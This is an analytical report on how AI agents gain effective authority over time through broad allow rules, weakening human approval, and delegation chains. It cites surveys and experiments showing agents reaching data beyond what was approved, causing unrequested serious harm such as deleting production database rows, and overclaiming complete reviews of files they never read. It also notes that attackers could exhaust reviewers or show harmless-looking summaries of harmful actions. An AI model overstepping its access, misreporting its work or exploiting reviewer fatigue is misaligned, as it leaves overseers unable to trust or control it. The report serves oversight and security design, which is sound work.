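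According to Atwell, agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and in every category of data they reach roughly twice as much as their companies allow. One IT executive in the survey described an agent with overly broad permissions that took data from the wrong system and caused inaccurate reports. However, the 41% is a share of respondents, several of whom may work for the same company. Atwell also does not consistently distinguish between what agents access and what they *can* access. She concedes that people can only guess at what agents are accessing, and a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents and other non-human identities their company used. The survey supports the view that agents often exceed their approved access, but 41% is not a reliable estimate of how often.

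### Broad allow rules

An allow rule expands what an agent can do without approval, but doesn't change the agent's account. People have the same incentive to add a rule as to grant a permission. Each approval request interrupts someone, and a rule ends the interruptions. Nothing later prompts that person to check whether the rule is still needed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. 62% of users had used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

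Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as permissive, because the agent can write a program to do nearly anything it could do in the shell. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who made a rule gave the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. If they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of all users did so.

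These figures come from product data, so they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to report. But Anthropic published them to promote auto mode as a replacement for approval requests, so it had a reason to show that requests were failing. The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who always work in bypass mode, and a few heavy users could account for many of the bypass sessions.

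At a point a week, the share would reach 100% in about a year, so this growth can't continue for long. Some of the rise may come from changes in who uses the product, but we would also expect a rise if people add rules more readily than they delete them. Switching to auto mode doesn't delete the broad rules, and they apply again when the user leaves it.

These settings are limited evidence about organisations. Some users work alone, and someone who creates a rule for a personal project has approved the agent's extra authority themselves. An employee who creates the same rule may not be the person accountable for the agent. If her laptop holds keys to company systems, she can extend the agent's authority over those systems without her manager knowing. But she may also be working in a sealed test environment, where unlimited shell use could do little harm. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish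 between these cases, and they don't cover agents like the invoice agent, whose settings an engineer controls.

The data are better evidence of what developers do when they can choose their own settings. A company that leaves the choice to its developers will probably see similar behaviour. Anthropic says that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Administrators can also limit developers' choice by setting a default mode for everyone.

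### Whether surplus access causes incidents

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports an incident rate of 76% at organisations that give AI systems more access than they need, against 17% at those that give them only what the task requires. Teleport sells access management for computing infrastructure. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders for the company by telephone in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes them as based in the United States.

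*2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), Teleport's blog post on the survey, gives the question about access as "Do AI systems often have more access than humans?" In reply, 51% said slightly more and 19% said significantly more. Teleport doesn't explain exactly how it formed the two groups, but it seems to have divided organisations by whether AI had more access than a person would, and to have counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. If 70% of organisations had an incident rate of 76% and the other 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be about 58%. That is close to the 59% that had confirmed or suspected an incident, and well above the 35% that had confirmed one. An AI system can have more access than a person would get without having more than its task needs. For example, an agent that does the work of two departments may need more access than any one employee.

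With about 60 organisations in the smaller group, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Pitts writes that least-privileged access "can reduce" incident rates by up to 4.5 times, but the survey can't show that access levels caused the difference. Organisations that use AI more heavily may give it more access and also have more occasions for something to go wrong. Teleport's own results support this explanation. The incident rate was 84% in financial services and 40% in retail, and Teleport thinks the difference probably arises because financial companies are further ahead in adopting AI. Organisations confident in their AI deployment also had a rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest, though the confidence itself probably didn't cause the incidents.

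Cause and effect may also run the other way. After an incident, people investigate and may discover that the AI system had too much access. An organisation without an incident has less reason to look and may wrongly believe that its permissions are tight. Each respondent answered both questions in the same interview, so an incident could also have influenced how they judged the access.

Teleport says that access level predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did. But it compared these factors one at a time, which doesn't rule out that they act together. A better test would compare organisations in the same industry with similar use of AI but different levels of access, or cut the permissions of some randomly chosen agents and compare their incidents with those of the other agents. Surplus access very likely makes some incidents worse, since an agent can't delete a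 database it can't reach. But Teleport's figures don't show how many incidents a company would avoid by removing surplus access.

### Why one-off surveys cannot show growth

Baron found that 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need (53% "somewhat" and 21% "strongly"). The statement was about agents in general, so someone could agree without having checked any agent's permissions. Even if the 74% were exact, it would describe the situation in January 2026 without explaining how it came about.

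Two hypothetical companies have agents that each hold 50 permissions and need 20. The first company gave its agents all 50 at launch and has not changed them since. The second gave each agent 10, and the number grew to 50 in about two and a half years at the model's rates of two grants and 2% removals a month. If asked about excess access, both companies would give the same answer, although only the second company's agents have gained permissions since launch.

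Repeating the survey would help only in part, because the set of agents would have changed. If a company doubles its number of agents in a year and gives the new ones few permissions, the average number of permissions per agent can fall even though every older agent has gained some. To measure growth, a company would have to compare each agent's permissions at two dates. It would also need the record of approvals and a test of the checks to measure trust creep.

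## How checking weakens as reliance grows

Trust creep can occur even if an organisation freezes the permissions of every agent it runs. At the manufacturer, a clerk no longer telephoning suppliers was enough to cause it. Checks like hers tend to weaken as reliance grows. Reliance is the degree to which people act on an agent's work without checking it, or can no longer work without it.

### Formal and real authority

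Economists have described a similar problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Top executives, for example, have formal authority over their company's divisions but often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects because they know less about them than the people proposing them. As long as the two sides' aims don't conflict too much, accepting a proposal is safer for the executives than overruling it blindly.

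In the model, a supervisor and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The supervisor finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. (This E is a number between 0 and 1, unlike the set of actions E(t) used earlier.) If the supervisor is informed, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project he prefers and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore in effect decides with probability

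(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the invoice agent has a well-founded proposal for 95% of invoices, so e = 0.95. If a clerk examines 80% of the proposals closely enough to judge them for herself, the agent in effect decides (1 − 0.80) × 0.95 = 19% of cases. If she examines only 8%, it in effect decides 0.92 × 0.95 = 87%, even though she can still reject any proposal.

The clerk doesn't have to become careless for this to happen. She may simply get more agents to supervise. When Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a supervisor with m subordinates, she chooses her level of attention so that

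(1 − αe) × B = g′(mE).

B is the value of her preferred project, and α is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. The right-hand side is the cost of a little more attention, which depends on the total she is already giving. If α, e and B stay the same, the total mE must stay the same too, so twice as many subordinates means half as much attention for each. For a clerk who starts with one agent and examines 80% of its proposals, the result is as follows:

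| Agents she supervises | Share of proposals she examines | Share each agent in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | 20% | 76% |
| 10 | 8% | 87% |

I have held effort (e) constant here, whereas in the original model subordinates work harder when their supervisor interferes less. Aghion and Tirole count this as a benefit of an overloaded supervisor. I see no obvious reason to expect the same benefit from software, so a company that has each clerk supervise many agents may lose control without gaining any initiative from the agents.

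E also depends on what the supervisor learns from proposals, not on how many she opens. A supervisor who opens every proposal but properly understands one in ten has an E of 0.1, and the agent in effect decides about 86% of cases.

### When checking less makes sense

The same equation shows why a sensible supervisor checks a good subordinate less. If the subordinate's proposals become better informed (a higher e) or closer to what she wants (a higher α), she gains less from investigating. Suppose there is one agent, e is 0.95, and the disutility of attention is g(E) = BE²/2, which gives E = 1 − αe. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, E falls from about 0.53 to 0.15, and the agent's real authority rises from 45% to 81%. The supervisor is right to move her attention to where it is worth more.

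This reasoning depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. One is that approving a proposal without examining it is better, on average, than refusing it. That is plausible for matching invoices, but not for the bank account changes in the earlier example, where a phone call costs much less than the average loss from approving a change unread. Aghion and Tirole note that when some projects would do harm, an uninformed supervisor can still use her formal authority to demand information before approving anything.

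The other assumption is that the supervisor knows α and e. A clerk has to estimate them from the errors she notices. When she checks less, she notices fewer errors, so her confidence can keep growing even after the agent becomes less reliable, for instance because a new supplier's invoices use a format that it misreads.

Interviews with AI users suggest that people often have reasons for checking less. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some reduced their oversight without noticing at the time. Others kept prompting, approving actions and asking the AI to fix problems without thinking about the content, and looked only at whether the final result worked. People who don't notice that they are checking less haven't weighed the risks, and can't tell a manager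 that the check has weakened.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people notice an automatic system's failures while they rely on it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes its experimental results as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance.

In one experiment, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The researchers measured how well people caught the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant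 routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with a variable one.

A system does not seem to need to be especially good for people to stop watching it closely, since the constant group included routines of low reliability. It may only need to be predictable. An agent that makes the same few errors every week could therefore make a clerk almost as inattentive as an agent that makes hardly any.

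The participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. They monitored poorly when they also had other things to do, as people in offices usually do. A clerk who confirms bank account changes between her own invoices is more like the participants who were also managing fuel than those who only monitored. Half-hour sessions in a simulator can't show what happens over months, though, and watching for a missed malfunction is simpler than judging whether an agent's action is right.

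### An experiment with planted commands

A recent Anthropic experiment directly tested how well people check AI agents. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

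The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also allow a comparison of which commands each one stopped:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from both the people and the classifier would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone, which caught 937. People were less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed (about 5%) than those it blocked (15%).

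Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that repeated requests wear down attention, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. The testers who had already answered 50 requests might have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

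Even early on, when reviewers had not had much time to tire, they stopped only 17% of dangerous commands. A check that weak is unlikely to stop a wrong action. If a company launched an agent with reviewers like these, actions that depended on their approval would therefore, by definition, be within the agent's effective authority from the first day. The agent would be over-permissioned at launch, and the later fall to 5% would make little difference to its authority.

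The 13.6% may be a poor guide to how a company's own staff would perform. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an announcement that made the product the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. The gap is large enough that the classifier's advantage on these commands is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment provides little evidence of how a trained clerk would handle ten requests a day.

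Anthropic's usage data suggest that how often people reject an agent's request depends on what they are asked to judge. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests in Claude Code, a little above the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans are fewer and easier to compare with what the user wanted. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another method, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

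The company also examined real sessions, outside the test environment, that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

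### From approving to monitoring

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this case with data from Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

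Anthropic suggests that users move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users review each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the people who use automatic approval most still oversee the agent, but in a different way, and some may have become better at judging when to intervene.

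Aghion and Tirole call a version of this arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without approval, and the supervisor can stop it later at a cost. She lets small departures from her wishes pass and intervenes only when enough is at stake. This can be better than approving everything or nothing, but it depends on her learning of a bad project while stopping it is still worth the cost. A developer can usually undo an edit to a file, but a treasurer may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudulent account.

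The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it first appears. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. The rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, their 9% rate means fewer interruptions per action than new users' 5%. New users can also stop an action by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) takes the more sceptical view that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

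According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Many of these users were evidently watching the task's progress, but they might not notice a command that sent data to the wrong place while the task was going well.

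The length of an agent's turn also limits how well a person can monitor it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gives someone little time to read and react. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. People were therefore less involved in the tasks where errors may be hardest to foresee, perhaps partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

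In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An agent that fails less needs less help, so falling intervention is not in itself a sign of complacency. But these users are software engineers at the company that makes the agent, and they can test its work before using it. Anthropic expects the shift to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

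I think the usage study gives good evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but poor evidence that the new way works. It doesn't measure how many errors users miss while monitoring. The experiment with planted commands did measure misses, but only for people answering approval requests. To test Anthropic's interpretation, researchers could plant dangerous actions in sessions with automatic approval and count how many of them users interrupted in time.

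### Habit and judgement

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% approved requests by default, and 31.8% became less involved after an agent had performed reliably several times.

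One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another had three hours to deliver something, read nothing, and shipped the result because it worked in a test. Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts that a supervisor investigates less when delay is harmful and the opportunity will soon expire, and that she approves without checking at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

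Most respondents still took risk into account. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and most were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Relaxing is reasonable when the agent can't reach anything important. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so their accounts of their own attention may not be fully reliable. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. They recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, so the respondents may also have stronger views about permissions than most practitioners.

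In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Like Anthropic's experiment, this suggests that requiring consent doesn't by itself stop an agent from going too far.

It is hard to tell from code review data whether people are approving work out of habit or judgement. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by AI agents and found that approvals rose while reviewers made 28% fewer comments on individual lines. The paper considers three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they were overworked, or they had fallen into approving by habit. It favours habit, arguing that reviewers who only trusted the code more would approve more of it but inspect it just as thoroughly.

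That argument is doubtful because less inspection is compatible with both explanations. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a rational supervisor inspects less when she has reason to trust her subordinate more. Reviewers would also write fewer comments if the code had fewer faults. The paper concedes that some of the reduced effort may be rational, but says the fall is too large for that to explain all of it.

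A better way to tell well-founded trust from habit is to see whether people still adjust their checking to the case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, and whether review time fails to rise as the agent's operations become more complex. The second sign is more telling, because a clerk who trusts the agent with routine invoices for good reason should still take longer over an unusual one. If she spends four seconds on each, she is probably approving by habit.

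Both habit and judgement can cause trust creep, but they need different responses. If the clerk has a good reason to stop checking small invoices, the manager can record that as an extension of the agent's authority. But if the clerk has drifted into approving everything, recording it would formally extend the agent's authority without a good reason.

Sending people more requests may make habitual approval worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day, three of them wrong. A clerk who sees only the 20 riskiest, including two of the wrong ones, might catch 80% of those two, or 1.6 errors a day. If she has to review all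 200 and her catch rate falls to 20%, she will catch only 0.6, so more errors will get through even though she reviews more proposals.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

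### Checking only the result

Many people deal with the volume of requests by letting the agent finish and then checking its output. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% checked the result afterwards, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. This can work well for software, because a test may reveal a mistake whatever steps led to it. It works less well when the mistake leaves no trace in the result.

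An agent's own report of its work is not a substitute for checking it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks with required files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. In runs with such claims, the agent was also more likely to miss faults that the researchers had planted than in runs where it opened every file.

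Suppose the invoice agent reports at the end of the month that it compared all 3,000 invoices with their delivery records. If it skipped the delivery records for 200 of them, the report and the list of matched invoices would look the same. The clerk could find out only by checking the log of records the agent opened or by repeating some of the comparisons. A manager who replaces approval of each match with a monthly report removes the check on whether the agent did the comparison, but may believe that the check has only moved to the end of the process.

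### Checks that organisations drop

Checking can also weaken because an organisation stops requiring it. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

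The 70% is one of the few figures about change over time, but it depends on people's memory of what they would have required a year before. It includes companies that stopped requiring approval for calendar invitations as well as those that stopped requiring it for payments. Some of these companies must have made the change by a recorded decision, which is not trust creep. The survey suggests that many of them would struggle to notice trust creep. Although 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

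ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* suggests a faster change. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The figures come from a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US by JumpCloud, which sells identity and access management and employs the article's author as a manager. A fall of 15 percentage points is too large to be sampling error if both surveys were of that size and reached similar organisations, but the article doesn't establish that they did. If the later survey included more companies that had only just adopted agents, the share could fall without any company having dropped a review.

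Darktrace, which sells AI for cybersecurity, found much more caution in a narrower setting. Its *Chapter 3* reports that 70% of the security professionals surveyed said the AI in their security operations centre could act only with human approval, while 14% let it take some remedial actions independently. To better understand its decisions first, 74% were limiting its autonomy. This is evidence against the idea that organisations are abandoning human approval everywhere. It is compatible with Illumio's result, since a company can remove approval from some tasks and keep it for its security systems.

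None of these surveys measured whether the remaining approvals stop errors. Darktrace's 70% includes any team in which a person has to consent, whether that person investigates each alert or approves them without looking. The share of organisations with a human approval step could stay the same for years while the agents' effective authority grew.

### When people can no longer check

A check is easy to restore only while someone still knows how to do it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents can act faster than people can review, until review becomes reflexive and reviewers disengage. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills and knowledge to judge the agents' work. The paper calls this problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist long before any failure gets through.

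At the manufacturer, clerks once matched every invoice themselves. They learned which suppliers delivered in several loads and which rounded their prices, and could often spot a wrong invoice at a glance. After two years with the agent, some of those clerks have left, and their replacements have only ever approved its matches. A manager who reads about a fraud elsewhere can order the team to check every invoice again, but the new clerks may not recognise a suspicious one. The team may also be too small, if the company cut it when the agent took over.

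By then the agent is also hard to switch off, though the manager has the same formal authority to do so as when she signed the request. If she suspends it while someone investigates an error, 3,000 invoices a month go back to people who have neither the time nor the practice to match them, and suppliers wait for their money. She therefore has a strong reason to keep the agent running and to accept its explanation of the error.

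## How authority passes and combines among many agents

A company that relies on one agent often deploys others later, and agents can hand work to one another. Suppose the manufacturer adds a coordinating agent that takes requests from clerks and passes parts of each job to specialised sub-agents. The clerks never deal with the sub-agents, some of which run for only a few seconds. The sub-agents get their authority through a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a person to an agent and then to further agents.

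### From the employee to the tool

A clerk notices that a supplier has charged €2,400 more than the purchase order allows. At nine o'clock she asks the coordinating agent to find out why by noon. Her request has a scope (this supplier's records, to read but not to change), a purpose (explaining the difference), a time limit (noon) and a responsible person (the clerk). Agents can drop any or all of these details as they pass the request along to the accounting system.

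When authority passes from a person to an agent, the limit on its scope can be the first thing lost. A clerk may send a coordinating agent a request with one supplier in mind, but the agent signs in with credentials that open every supplier's records, because the IT department issued them months earlier for all the agent's work. Surapani and colleagues include the organisation that deploys the agent as a separate link in the chain, since it supplies the credentials and sets the policies.

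The coordinating agent then sends a sub-agent to search the correspondence about the order. If the system can't issue a narrower credential for this job, the coordinating agent may share its own. Bucci and Lu warn in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that sharing credentials this way makes it harder to trace actions and hold anyone accountable for them.

The purpose tends to get lost at the same step. As Bucci and colleagues point out, a credential records what its holder may do but not why. The sub-agent has been told to collect the correspondence, and may not know that the clerk cares about prices, not a legal dispute with the same supplier. A human assistant might stop and ask, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that current agents comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unchallenged.

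The time limit fails if the credential remains valid after the job ends. The clerk has her answer by noon, but the sub-agent is still searching, and its credential works until Friday. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". The credential is valid and every check passes, although there is no longer any reason for the work.

Finally, the accounting system logs the account that made the request. That may be the sub-agent's account, and the sub-agent may have shut down by the time anyone reads the log. The entry may contain no link to the clerk. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard method for passing authority between services, can record who is acting for whom. But Bucci and colleagues object that only the server that issues the tokens can read this record, and that nothing protects it from tampering.

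### The narrowing rule

A simple rule would stop the scope from growing along the way: a sub-agent's authority must lie within both its parent's authority and the needs of its task. Let P be the set of actions the parent may take, T the set the task needs and S the set the sub-agent may take. Then

S ⊆ P ∩ T.

Security specialists call this narrowing "attenuation". If every link obeys the rule, no agent in the chain can do anything that the person at the start could not. Suppose the coordinating agent sends a sub-agent to find out whether the supplier made a second delivery:

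| Action | Parent may do it | Task needs it | Sub-agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this supplier's delivery records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other suppliers' delivery records | Yes | No | No |
| Draft emails to suppliers | Yes | No | No |
| Look up shipments in the carrier's system | No | Yes | No |

The sub-agent can't look up the shipment, although the task calls for it, because its parent can't pass on access it doesn't have. The sub-agent has to report that it couldn't check, and someone at the company can then decide whether to extend its authority.

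Now suppose the engineer saved time by letting all the agents sign in with one service account. Baron's survey found that such sharing is common. One of the manufacturer's other agents updates supplier records, so the shared account can change suppliers' bank account numbers. The sub-agent that went to read delivery records can now change those numbers too. Its parent may have told it only to read, but the accounting system enforces only the shared account's permissions. S is now whatever that account can do, regardless of P and T.

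A shared account also spreads later changes, much as the clerk role does. If the engineer adds a permission for one agent, every other agent on the account gains it.

Bucci and colleagues think it would be a mistake to avoid these problems by forbidding agents to delegate, because agents that can't pass on a narrower permission end up sharing credentials. They want systems to enforce the narrowing each time one agent delegates to another.

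Proposals differ on how strict the rule should be. Tomašev and colleagues want a parent to pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which determine which of its permissions an agent may pass on. Bucci and colleagues let a parent pass on everything it has, and let a sub-agent combine this with permissions of its own. Their version is more practical, since companies often build specialised agents to do things that the coordinating agent can't. But it allows a sub-agent to have more authority than its parent, and the parent can then use the sub-agent to do things that the parent couldn't do itself.

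### Access through a colleague's agent

People can gain access in the same way. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents. They report that an agent usually runs with the access of the employee who created it. One interviewee in healthcare described what happens when an employee with access to protected health information (PHI) builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access: "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent".

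This breaks the narrowing rule at the first link, because the colleague starts the chain and the agent has authority that she lacks. Computer scientists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own valid authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. Neither a review of the colleague's account nor a comparison of the agent's permissions before and after would find anything wrong. But the agent can now disclose patients' information to someone new, which is trust creep if nobody approved it.

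The same thing can happen between agents when one with little access sends a request to one with more. Interviewees also feared longer chains, in which a company's agent deals with a third party's agent that is connected without authorisation to a fourth or fifth party.

The interviews show that practitioners recognise the problem, but not how common it is. Elsayed and Jones don't report how many of the 10 interviewees described it, and both work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. They also surveyed 370 executives about what would make them trust agents. Of these, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. These answers show demand for remedies but are little evidence of how often agents expose data. A company can prevent this particular problem by having the agent use the access of whoever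 is asking, so that the colleague would see only what she could see anyway.

### When approved grants combine

Many companies separate duties so that no employee can both create a supplier and approve payments to it. Otherwise, someone could invent a supplier and pay it. Suppose the manufacturer has given these two duties to separate agents, and a coordinating agent can call both:

| Agent | Approved authority | Who approved it |
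|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Create supplier records | Purchasing manager |
| Payment agent | Approve payments under €5,000 | Treasurer |
| Coordinating agent | Call the other two agents | Head of IT |

A clerk tells the coordinating agent to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices. One is a forgery from a company that isn't in the accounting system, so the payment fails. The coordinating agent asks the supplier agent to add the company, then asks the payment agent to approve the payment again, which now succeeds. No agent acted maliciously or exceeded its approved authority, but together they added a supplier and approved a payment to it, which the company forbids any employee to do alone.

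The narrowing rule held throughout. The coordinating agent passed on no permissions, because the other two agents already had their own. Giving the coordinating agent both permissions and having it pass one to each sub-agent wouldn't help. Each sub-agent's authority would be properly narrow, but the coordinating agent would have both permissions. The rule limits only how much authority an agent gets from its parent, so it doesn't enforce separation of duties, which restricts what powers may be combined.

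To describe the difference, let G be what an agent may do itself and R everything it can bring about, including through agents it can call. Then

R(coordinating) = G(coordinating) ∪ R(supplier) ∪ R(payment).

No agent's G contains both "create supplier" and "approve payment", but the coordinating agent's R does.

R shows what an agent could bring about if the others did as it asked. How much of this is effective authority depends on whether those agents would refuse a wrong request. If the payment agent approves anything with matching documents, it is no check on the coordinating agent. It could be a check if it looked for evidence elsewhere, such as the supplier's entry in a public company register.

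Two agents built on the same model may fall for the same forgery. If each misses 10% of forged invoices and their mistakes are independent, 1% of forgeries get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 10% do, and the second agent catches nothing the first missed. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that dependence on a few underlying models can create a single point of failure.

### Why reviewing agents singly misses this

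Suppose each manager reviews the agent she approved. The purchasing manager confirms that the supplier agent needs to create suppliers, the treasurer confirms that the payment agent needs to approve payments, and the head of IT confirms that the coordinating agent needs to call both. All three may be right, but nobody has asked them whether one agent should be able to trigger both actions.

Comparing each agent's permissions at two dates doesn't reveal it either, even though a single new connection can add more authority than a year of small grants. Suppose the coordinating agent could at first call only the supplier agent, and in May the engineer connected it to the payment agent. No agent's permissions in the accounting system changed, but the coordinating agent's R grew to include everything the payment agent could do.

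To find such combinations, a reviewer needs a map of which agents can call which others and a list of the combinations the company forbids. For each agent, she can follow the connections, collect every permission she reaches and compare them with the list. One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees asked for such a map, showing the agents one, two and three steps from an application.

This method will raise many false alarms. A coordinating agent that can call most of a company's agents can in principle combine almost any of their powers, even if some of those agents would refuse. Applying the rule to each transaction is more precise. The payment system would refuse to pay a supplier if the request came from the same chain that created that supplier, and the coordinating agent could still use both agents for unrelated work. But the payment system would have to know which chain created the supplier,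 so the company needs a record that stays intact along the whole chain.

Bucci and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of any layer that evaluates an agent's delegations together when it acts. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name the two main unresolved gaps as "aggregation bounds" and enforcement while agents run.

### Three proposals

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that each agent answer for the agents it delegates to. If A delegates to B and B to C, B checks C's work and signs a report on it. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels credentials along the whole chain. Long chains have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask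 the person for fresh authority.

Inside a company, the only useful option seems to be for an agent to stop and ask. As Bucci and colleagues observe, people can sanction only the person or institution behind an agent, not the agent itself. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check before deployment that the permissions it grants, taken together, stay within its safety limits. The code could include a separation-of-duties rule, but their framework is conceptual and they report no test of it.

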